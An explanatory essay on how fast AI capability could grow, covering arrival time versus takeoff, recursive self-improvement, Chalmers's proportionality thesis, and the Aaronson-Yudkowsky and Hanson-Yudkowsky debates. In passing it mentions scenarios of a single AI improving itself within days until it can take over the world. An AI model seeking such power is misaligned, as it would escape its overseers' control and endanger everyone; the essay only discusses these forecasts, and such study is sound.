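# How Fast AI Capability Could Grow: A Rise over Millennia or an Intelligence Explosion

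## Two timescales and what counts as an explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would do that research better still, so progress would keep accelerating. Some researchers think such a burst could take AI from human ability to far beyond it in years or less. Others have expected AI to take centuries or even millennia to reach and surpass human ability. A view between the two is that growth could be very fast without ever becoming an explosion.

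In a recorded dialogue in 2009, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about how fast AI capability could grow. Aaronson later said that he had been wrong about the timing. But "the timing" can refer to two different periods, and people who argue about the speed of AI often fail to distinguish them.

### Arrival time and takeoff

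Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do, including AI research. Arrival time is the time from now until human-level AI exists. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Someone can be badly wrong about arrival time and right about how long takeoff lasts, or the reverse.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) estimated the time to human-level AI separately from the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. He put human-level AI "within centuries", AI smarter than any person "within decades" of that, and superintelligence "within decades" of the second step. He described superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He meant these figures to be cautious. He thought the odds of human-level AI before 2100 were somewhat better than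 even, and that "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom thought getting from the AI of his day to human level looked much harder than getting from human level to superintelligence. He wrote that the wait for human-level AI might therefore be long, and that the last stage might still take "days rather than years". The opposite pairing, a short wait followed by a slow takeoff, is just as coherent. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described four possibilities, in which AGI (artificial general intelligence, a near relative of human-level AI) arrives soon or far in the future and takeoff is slow or fast. According to the statement, many at the company considered an early arrival with a slow takeoff the safest of the four.

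| | Sudden takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | AI matches people within a few decades and leaves them far behind almost at once | AI matches people within a few decades, then takes generations to get far ahead |
| Late arrival | AI stays below human level for centuries, then passes it in days or months (the pairing that Bostrom allowed for) | AI stays below human level for centuries, and needs centuries more to get far ahead |

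For the rise to take millennia, only one of the two stretches has to be slow, and it can be either one. If human-level AI took three thousand years and superintelligence followed over a weekend, the whole rise would have taken millennia and still ended in an explosion. Anyone who thinks there will be no explosion therefore needs to argue that takeoff will be slow. Reasons why human-level AI is far off support that conclusion only if the same obstacles would still slow progress once AI can work on them too.

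The two timescales may still influence each other. OpenAI linked an early arrival with a slow takeoff because of the "compute overhang", meaning computing power that already exists when the right methods are found. The longer people take to find those methods, the more chips may be available to the first human-level system. By this reasoning, a late arrival makes a sudden takeoff more likely.

Words like "slow" and "soon" are also ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a later classification of Bostrom's based on duration: a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-year takeoff counts as moderate on that scale, though few governments would consider it moderate. In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued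 that "soon" means little until one names the other process it has to beat. For example, a cancer that kills in ten years is slow or fast depending on how long the cure takes. He also sketched a possible rise that is enormous but gradual, with as much change in the next 300 years as in the last 100,000, and each generation only somewhat more capable than the one before. He contrasted this with a single machine in a basement that grows over a weekend until it can take over the world.

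Arrival time is just as sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap reflects the difference between what machines can do and what employers hand over to them.

### Recursive self-improvement and Good's idea

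The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

The process Good had in mind is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, both for a system that edits its own files and for one that helps to build an entirely new successor. He also includes the early stages, in which people still do almost all of the work, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Fortune (2026) reported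 in September that OpenAI's AI agents do over three days' worth of research for each day its human researchers work. However, research output is an input to the loop, and three times as much of it need not make the next model three times better or make it arrive in a third of the time.

A loop's generation time is the time from an AI to the improved AI that it helps to build. In Ord's examples, a better scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and feeds it its tasks, might take seconds to design. Better pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, takes months. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out unless the slow loops run as well.

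Writers differ on how much of this counts as an "explosion". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already used "explosive", and explained in a note that he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares progress with the past, so steady but very fast progress would meet it. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers required only a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the reissue of an older expert survey, describes growth well beyond human ability and "perhaps even an accelerating rate of growth". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is mostly about the consequences for technology at large, and its main forecast is a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten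 years.

These are different predictions, and evidence for one may not support another. The sense worth arguing about is the narrow one, in which an intelligence explosion is a takeoff where recursive self-improvement keeps progress accelerating. A century of technological progress in a decade would be astonishing, but it might not meet this definition, because it could come from a single large speed-up followed by a steady pace.

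### Three patterns of growth

Growth in a measure of AI capability can be classified by how its doubling time changes. If each doubling takes longer than the last, growth is slower than exponential, though it may continue forever. If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential, as an intelligence explosion requires.

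Recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time by adding more and better researchers. Diminishing returns lengthen it, because each further improvement tends to require more research effort than the last. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer could change over time. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over the research from people, settle into a fast exponential once it has done so, and finally level off near some ceiling.

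The growth pattern alone does not determine how long a takeoff lasts. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold rise, take a millennium at a constant rate of one per century and ten months at a constant rate of one per month. This range of possible speeds leaves room for the middle view. It also explains why Ord does not find the absence of an explosion reassuring. If AI merely made research run ten times as fast, with the curve otherwise unchanged, each year would bring a decade's progress, which he already considers dangerous.

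In singular growth, doubling times shrink so fast that the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Most people who hear the word "singularity" probably imagine something like this, but Chalmers distinguished several senses of the word and treated growth to infinity as only the strictest.

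Growth can have ever-shorter doubling times without reaching infinity by any finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after, and so on. However much a system gains on each trip around the loop, it can't reach infinity by a given date if it completes only finitely many trips before then. The generation time, which is how long each trip takes, must therefore fall towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many trips before that date. Ord considers this very hard to achieve, since training a model or building a chip always takes some minimum time.

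He is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real curve would go to infinity. So the objection that nothing physical grows without limit refutes very little. An explosion could take AI from human level to far beyond it and still stop at some ceiling.

### Why "twice as intelligent" needs a measure

To say that capability has doubled, we need a unit to measure it in, and researchers haven't agreed on one, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. Many test AI on large collections of tasks and count the successes. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Ord cites, holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so what a system can do matters less than how much data and computing it needed to learn it. Which of two systems ranks as more intelligent could depend on which view one takes.

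People who agree on how to rank systems by capability could still disagree about what numbers to assign them. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly over time. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord notes that it is unclear which description is better.

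The choice of scale can therefore make an acceleration appear or disappear. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He responded by accepting only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of what "far more intelligent" means, which is reasonable but leaves a lot to judgement. Singular growth, however, remains singular on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity passes every bound before some date, so does its logarithm.

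Even singular growth can be an artefact of the measure. Suppose a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none. Its average time between failures goes to infinity, but its share of correct answers only rises to 100 per cent. Ord sees something similar in the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. So "twice as intelligent" and "growing exponentially" have no definite meaning until somebody states the measure.

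### Working memory as a test case

Chalmers proposed a version of the argument for an explosion that does not use the word "intelligence". It applies to any capacity that can be compared between systems, such as skill at programming. If more of that capacity brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems that have it, the capacity will explode unless something intervenes, and other capacities will rise with it to the extent that they depend on it. The dispute is then about particular abilities and how they are linked.

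Working memory, which holds the items a mind is using at a given moment, is one of the few components of human thought that can be counted in units. It holds only a handful of items, and going from five to ten is a doubling, with no need to choose between a rating and its logarithm. That makes it a good test of the slow view. If enlarging working memory even from five items to ten were very hard for reasons that apply to any mind, and not just to brains, that would be a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

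The count depends on what goes into an item. Psychologists call a group of elements that memory treats as one item a "chunk". A reader holds a familiar word as a single chunk, while the same letters in random order take up several. Language models also have a countable limit, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It may or may not do the job that working memory does in people.

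Doubling working memory alone would not double a mind's intelligence. It also isn't obvious that Chalmers's condition is met here, since a designer who can hold ten items in mind may be no better at building one who can hold twenty. Working memory also limits the people who study AI. Interpretability research works out what an AI system computes internally and explains it in terms people can understand, but people still have to follow those explanations with ordinary human working memory.

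## The case that progress takes centuries or millennia

Scott Aaronson's forecast of thousands of years is about when computers smarter than people will arrive. He accepted that people could build such computers, and that those computers could build even smarter ones, up to whatever limit physics sets. But he doubted that this would start any time soon.

In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that, if forced to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by about 2045 people would be able to upload their brains to computers and live for ever.

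### A million little keys

Most of the post explains why Aaronson had chosen to work on other things, and only parts of it bear on how long AI would take. One part draws on his own field, theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem exactly and know what would count as a solution without having any idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. Many easier questions that had to be answered before human-level AI were still open, and Aaronson compared guessing the remaining time to judging the distance to a summit through fog.

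His experience of AI research supported the same view. At twelve he had tried to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, and got stuck on the part that had to understand the questions. As a student he programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and studied machine learning at Berkeley. He saw plenty of exciting progress, but he thought the field had a very long way to go because its goal was to reproduce what evolution had taken a billion years to make. He argued that a science can do well and still not reach its final goal within anyone's lifetime.

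He also thought that technology in general was slowing down, and in replies to readers of the post he predicted less technological change in the twenty-first century than in the twentieth. He argued that the life of an average American had changed more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000, that single processor cores had stopped getting much faster, and that space exploration had retreated after the Moon landings. Michael Vassar, a reader who disagreed with him about much else, argued that science had kept up a steady pace only because investment in it grew exponentially, and that the world might run out of new populations to bring into research within 30 or 40 years. That shortage could slow progress toward human-level AI, but it would end once such AI arrived, because the AI would itself be a new population of researchers.

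Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. Physicists know how stars form from hydrogen, so they can be fairly sure that nobody will find a shortcut to making one, but nobody understood AI that well. A problem feels hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, and people mistake that feeling for evidence about when it will be solved. He wrote that aircraft and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five.

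Aaronson answered that he was only guessing. He disputed the atomic example, saying that physicists in the 1930s had quickly seen that a bomb was feasible if a whole country turned itself into a uranium factory. Vassar countered, citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, that most physicists still thought a nuclear chain reaction was impossible in 1939.

Aaronson suspected that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the phrase "AI's key". He thought AI was more like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more little keys. If so, no single discovery could suddenly bring human-level AI within reach. Bram Cohen, a programmer, made a similar point in a comment on Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009). He suspected that understanding even an ant depended less on deep general concepts than on a very long list of clever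 tricks.

William Newman, another reader of the 2008 post, thought that a rough count of the genes that lay out a baby's brain limits how long such a list could be. The count suggested to him that a machine able to learn as well as a baby need be no more complicated than Unix, a computer operating system. Engineers had usually needed only about a decade to work out such designs once affordable hardware existed, and he expected hardware to match the brain within ten years. By his reasoning, the machine would arrive by about 2028.

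The time evolution took is also a poor guide to how long engineers will need, because natural selection searches blindly. As a reader of the 2009 post pointed out, nature took more than three billion years to produce flight, and jets now fly faster than any bird.

Vassar objected to the idea of a slog. He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia of it. Aaronson's own post contained a reason for this, since he had argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. That makes thousands of years of work towards one fixed goal an odd prediction. In response to Vassar, Aaronson restored a phrase he had cut from his draft about possible "black swans", meaning surprises that change the terms of the question. He said his estimate was for how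 long AI would take without any black swans, and that their absence was far from a safe assumption.

Robin Hanson accepted much of this and still expected machines with human abilities fairly soon. In *Aaronson on Singularity* (2008), he agreed that hand-coded AI was very hard and far off. But he thought people would likely be able to scan a brain in detail and run a copy of it as software within half a century or so. The copy could work without anyone understanding how, so the million little keys would matter much less.

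### The exchange of 2009

Yudkowsky and Aaronson returned to the subject in a 2009 dialogue. Yudkowsky said it seemed obvious to him that in the "not-too-distant future" people would build an AI able to improve itself, and that it would then rapidly become a superintelligence. He asked whether Aaronson found this obvious too. Aaronson objected mainly to "not-too-distant". He knew of no reason in principle why it couldn't happen eventually, and thought they disagreed about how long it would take. Yudkowsky estimated one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Aaronson said that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him.

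Yudkowsky compared this with the history of science, asking whether Aaronson meant that four to six times the distance from Galileo to the present still lay ahead. Aaronson said yes. Yudkowsky said that nobody knows what a thousand years of science amounts to, because science has not existed that long.

When Yudkowsky asked for his reasons, Aaronson pointed to the previous fifty years of AI research. According to a famous story, researchers in the 1960s had considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate. They had since learned that they were competing with a billion years of evolution. Expecting a problem to take one summer when it goes on to take half a century is good evidence that experts misjudge hard problems, but weaker evidence that progress will take millennia.

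Aaronson then explained that "a few thousand years" meant only that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so the answer could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. He had considered moving towards the shorter estimates of people whose judgement he respected, but had not found a compelling enough reason.

Yudkowsky replied that someone who literally reasoned this way should expect AI to take about as long again as it had already taken. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of the 1950s, where the field got its name, that meant another 50 or 60 years. He acknowledged that if AI did take another 50 years, a person following this rule would still be predicting a further 100 years two days before it arrived. Aaronson said he meant that he couldn't choose between, say, 10³ and 10⁴ years, not that he put equal probability on all exponents, which no proper probability distribution can do.

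Yudkowsky found it odd that a species which had started building serious computers only about 65 years earlier should still have a hundred times as much work to do. He asked whether people that far in the future would own moon-sized quantum computers and still be unable to get human-level intelligence out of them. Aaronson thought this plausible, although he expected engineers to shrink the components instead of building anything that large.

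Yudkowsky then suggested that Aaronson had said 5,000 years because building intelligence felt extremely hard and the number sounded equally impressive, rather than because he had really estimated the time. "I think that's basically correct," Aaronson said. He was willing to assign probabilities only where he felt he understood the range of possibilities, and had given a number here because he liked to play games.

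Aaronson had no intuition that ruled out superintelligence within twenty years if it came from nine people doing mathematics in a basement. But he thought most technology came from a worldwide effort, and that secret projects such as the Manhattan Project were rare exceptions. He therefore expected plenty of warning, with ant-level and frog-level AI along the way. Yudkowsky thought AI had already passed the ant level, but Aaronson wondered how anyone could judge that.

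The ants and frogs come before human-level AI, so none of this implies a slow takeoff. A commenter signing as Job on Aaronson's post about the dialogue did give a reason to expect one. He argued that a super AI could not work out everything by deduction alone. It would have to test its ideas in the real world, and experiments take time. He thought even thousands of years was too low an estimate. His point applies both before and after human-level AI, but the delay depends on the experiment. A new drug may need years of trials, while testing a new way of training a model requires only computers.

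### What uncertainty in the exponent implies

Being uncertain about the exponent means treating every factor of ten as equally likely. Suppose human-level AI will take between 10 and 100,000 years. That range contains four factors of ten, each with a probability of one quarter: 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000. The median wait is 1,000 years, which seems to fit the slow view, but there is still a one-in-four chance that AI arrives in 10 to 100 years, the "one to ten decades" that Yudkowsky gave.

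If the wait is log-uniformly distributed between L and U years, the probability that it ends within t years is log(t/L) divided by log(U/L), for any t between L and U. With L at 10 and U at 100,000, the probability that it ends within fifty years is log 5 divided by log 10,000, or about 17 per cent. Other choices of L and U give quite different answers.

| Shortest wait | Longest wait | Chance within 100 years | Median wait |
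|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 years | 40% | about 320 years |
| 10 years | 100,000 years | 25% | 1,000 years |
| 10 years | 1,000,000 years | 20% | about 3,200 years |
| 100 years | 100,000 years | 0% | about 3,200 years |

The last two rows have the same median, so someone who held either view could honestly say "a few thousand years". Yet the chance of human-level AI arriving within a century is 20 per cent in one row and zero in the other. Raising the longest wait from 100,000 years to a million lowers the chance only from 25 to 20 per cent, while raising the shortest wait from 10 years to 100 reduces it to zero.

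The case for slow progress therefore depends on the lower bound, which needs its own argument. Aaronson gave a range that started at "hundreds of years". His reasons for thinking AI is hard may make a short wait less likely, but none of them rules one out.

Yudkowsky's rule, that AI should take about as long again as it has already taken, needs the further assumption that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere within the total time. Let t be the years already spent and T the total. An even spread over exponents gives each possible T a weight proportional to 1/T. Under the further assumption, the chance of finding ourselves t years in is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T², so the probability that the total exceeds x years is t/x. This is one half when x is twice t, so the median remaining wait equals the time already spent. If people have worked on AI for fifty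 years, the probability that the total exceeds 5,000 years is 1 per cent. The calculation uses no information about AI except how long people have worked on it, so it is hardly a forecast, but it does show that ignorance alone is not a reason to expect progress to take millennia.

### Hanson's extrapolation from experts' estimates

Hanson tried to estimate the pace of AI progress from data. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he described asking a few researchers at a conference, all with at least twenty years in their field, how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in the past twenty years, measured from where it stood at the start of that period. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. If the field covers 10 per cent of the distance every twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 years, of which 180 remain. At 5 per cent,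 380 years remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and "maybe a great many centuries".

Over the next five years Hanson added more answers. He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes. Boi Faltings said that computers had already passed people at constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling. Claire Cardie put natural language processing 20 per cent of the way to human level, and Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5 per cent. Thore Husfeldt gave less than half a per cent for explanations that people can understand, which implies a wait of about 4,000 years or more. Hanson's method can therefore give an estimate of millennia if human-level AI has to wait for its slowest part.

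*Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, made the milder assumption that AI reaches human level when the median subfield does. On that assumption, Hanson's answers gave 372 years from 2020. The same method gave 36 years when applied to 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

Much of that tenfold gap seems to come from differences in respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Only eight respondents to the 2016 survey had that much experience, and their answers implied 142 years, compared with 24 for those with less than ten years' experience. Newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen. But if most of the progress was recent, as AI Impacts suggested, veterans would also report lower rates because their averages include the slow early years. Two-thirds of the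 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating.

Hanson's own list also suggests that the steady rate his method assumes may have stopped holding while he was still collecting answers. According to the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, none of the answers he added in 2012 or 2013 mentioned acceleration. From 2014 onwards, four people reported acceleration and two reported a slowdown. In Hanson's notes, three of the four who reported acceleration dated it to the previous two to five years.

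Assuming a steady rate is risky when something grows exponentially. Savings of $1,000 that double every ten years reach $128,000 after seventy years, about 13 per cent of a $1 million goal. By Hanson's method, the goal would still be more than 450 years away, but three more doublings would reach it in thirty years.

Hanson could fairly reply that he had asked about acceleration and that his first respondents saw none. But computing power grew very fast over those decades, which raises a different problem. If every twenty years of steady progress takes a thousandfold increase in computing, then 372 years of progress would need about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing as researchers started with. Evolution produced human minds with far less. So either less progress remains than the percentages suggest, or later progress will be faster than early progress. The best defense of the long estimate is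 to deny that computing power was what limited the field.

When asked directly, the experts also gave much shorter forecasts than Hanson's estimate of centuries. The median in the 2016 survey was 40 years. The 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues cite comes from the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

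Hanson's own view changed little. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several.

### What Aaronson took back

After the 2009 dialogue, a reader asked Aaronson what human intelligence does that computers could not yet do and were unlikely to do in the next twenty years. Aaronson replied, "Write your comment." Computers could write such a comment well before the twenty years had passed.

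In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson admitted that he should have taken more seriously the prospect that AI would start to transform civilisation within a decade. He counted among recent surprises a neural network that had learned from internet text and conversed "more intelligently than most humans". Extrapolating Cardie's estimate for natural language processing at a steady rate from 2013 would have put human-level language ability in the 2090s.

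He still defended part of his record. Yudkowsky had seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and nobody did. Progress came from scaling neural networks, which means making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Neither man had foreseen how far that would go. Scaling also doesn't look much like a million little keys, since one general method solved many different problems.

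Aaronson also noted that hardly anyone, including most AI experts, had predicted the rise of neural networks from about 2012. Kurzweil had, but he had made so many absurdly precise forecasts that Aaronson couldn't believe his method was sound. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to expect it. Researchers still couldn't explain deep learning well enough to predict which abilities would appear at which scale. Once Aaronson saw the evidence, around the time of the pandemic, he quickly changed his mind and joined OpenAI to work on AI safety.

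One of his memories fits this defence less well. In 2014 he thought somebody should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it, and assumed they had a good reason.

His diagnosis of the mistake matters more than any of these points. When he said that, for all he knew, AI might take thousands of years, he thought he was being as uncertain as anyone could be. But he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted none. In effect, he was forecasting that things would stay much as they were. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. In terms of the worked example, he had treated uncertainty about the exponent as a lower bound of a hundred years. Not knowing how AI will develop is no reason to expect an explosion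 either.

Some experts who commented on the post had drawn similar lessons. Misha Belkin wrote that, as far as anyone knew in 2010, the necessary methods could just as well have taken 100 or even 1,000 years to develop. He now thought he and his colleagues had overestimated both their theories of learning and the complexity of the human brain. Peter Norvig, one of the researchers Hanson had asked about progress, said he still found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic but had come to trust them more than his own.

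Mark Srednicki, the first to comment, wrote that radical uncertainty about the timing of superhuman AI was "still the correct position", and that he had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close. He wanted to see an AI find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how common prime numbers are, given only the elementary facts that the proof needs. He noted that ChatGPT, as of December 2023, had not even learned to multiply. Anyone who argues from what AI can't yet do has to check again with each new model. Srednicki was also defending uncertainty rather than a specific figure, so his position allows for twenty years as well as thousands.

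## The case for a sudden intelligence explosion

I. J. Good made the best-known argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), that a machine far smarter than people could design even better machines. He also thought that people would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who introduced the word "singularity" into this debate, quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity*. Good was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

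### Gaps in Good's argument

Good's argument starts with a machine already far above human level, which he called "ultraintelligent". A takeoff ends at roughly that level, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect AI to take a century to get there from human level.

Good also compared the machine with one person at a time, but no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could outperform every individual engineer and still design worse machines than the whole industry does. Many copies of it might match the industry, but that would depend on the number of copies. Good's claim that the machine could design "better" machines would also be true if they were only slightly better and took a very long time to design.

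### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers addressed the first of these gaps by making each of the three steps he dated a separate premise: human-level AI will come, AI smarter than any person will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to build other intelligent systems.

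He supports the first premise with two arguments about when AI will arrive: the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

The second premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Nor is copying a brain, because a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thought that even a non-extendible method would probably help people find an extendible one.

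The third premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, introduces the claim about speed. It states that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers described it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

Let G(x) be how much of some capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of that capacity in any system that x could build. The thesis is that whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b). Suppose people have a level of 1 and can build a system with a level of 1.1. That system is 1.1 times as capable as its makers, so the best system it can build is at least 1.1 times as capable as the best they can build, which gives a level of at least 1.21. After n generations the level is at least 1.1 to the power n, so it passes a hundred times the human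 level by the 49th generation. If each generation doubled the capacity instead, seven would be enough.

The thesis gives no length for a generation. Forty-nine generations would take about 25 years at six months each, but less than a year at one week each. If every generation brings the same 10 per cent gain and takes the same time, growth is only exponential. An explosion in the narrow sense requires the gains to get larger or the generations to get shorter.

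Chalmers therefore added another premise, that AI smarter than people would run on hardware much faster than brains. He also described a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out in 1985. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once AI does the designing, each doubling also speeds up the designers and halves the time to the next, so growth is singular and reaches infinity after four years. By 2010 the essay's web page was labelled "obsolete", and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends. Ord's point about minimum times applies here too, since faster designers still have to wait for chips to be made.

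The proportionality thesis could also be false. Chalmers described a 10 per cent increase in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued for ever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but suspected that a 10 per cent increase would more often lead to a larger one. As evidence, he noted that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

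Turing's case shows that small differences in ability can make a large difference to what someone invents. But neither Turing nor anyone else has designed a mind smarter than their own, so his case doesn't show how the difficulty of that task increases. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was a lack of motivation, because people or the AI systems might choose not to build the next generation.

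### Yudkowsky and Hanson on chimpanzees and humans

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the speed of takeoff on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position as saying that a single computer could go "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. In Yudkowsky's own account, an AI that works on improving itself would hardly improve below some threshold of ability, but would improve very rapidly above it.

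One of Yudkowsky's main reasons came from human evolution, which he took to show that a modest change to a brain can have enormous effects on what it can do. He imagined two observers arguing about what early humans might achieve with their new brains and language. The sceptic points out that humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and share 95 per cent of their genes, so if humans can build on each other's ideas, chimpanzees should do it 95 per cent as well. Humans went on to build cities and rockets, while chimpanzees built neither.

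He used the same history to argue against diminishing returns. People often asked him whether each equal step in intelligence might require exponentially more redesign than the last. He answered that the human line had been under roughly constant selection pressure, and that later improvements don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones.

Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. Once the human line had found its key innovations, they could spread only as humans spread. Ideas do cross between groups of people, by imitation and conversation, which has limited the lead of the first group to have an idea. He asked what would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that the explosion would come from changes to the mind itself, which he thought were nothing like the ordinary inventions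 that economists study.

Hanson's reply is a good reason to doubt that a single project would leave all the others behind, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI as a whole would improve suddenly. If a small change to an AI's design had effects as large as those of the change from ape to human, and every laboratory copied it within a month, the takeoff would still be very fast.

The evolutionary argument has other weaknesses. It is about what a better brain can do in the world, not how well a better mind can build the next one, which is the subject of the proportionality thesis. Humans have not yet used their brains to redesign their brains. The evolutionary timescale is also hard to apply to AI. The changes that separate people from chimpanzees took a few million years, which is short for evolution, but we can't infer from this how many months of engineering the equivalent changes to an AI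 would take.

### Better tools and better minds

Hanson's favourite comparison was with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He argued that Engelbart had come closer than anyone to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would rapidly improve each other. His team built many of them, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

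Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better than Engelbart's team.

Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". A mouse helps a person work but leaves the brain that invented it unchanged. He thought nearly all of history had followed this pattern. Evolution produced better and better animals, but the way evolution works changed little, apart from rare exceptions such as the invention of sex. People then built better and better technology with brains much like those of the first farmers. Writing and science improved how people think, but only a little compared with what the brain already did. An AI that understood its own design could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements.

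Yudkowsky illustrated this with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion would need faster growth than that. Yudkowsky thought technology had been improving at an accelerating rate even while brains stayed the same, so improving the brain as well should make growth faster than exponential. He admitted that this was reasoning by analogy, which could support qualitative predictions at best.

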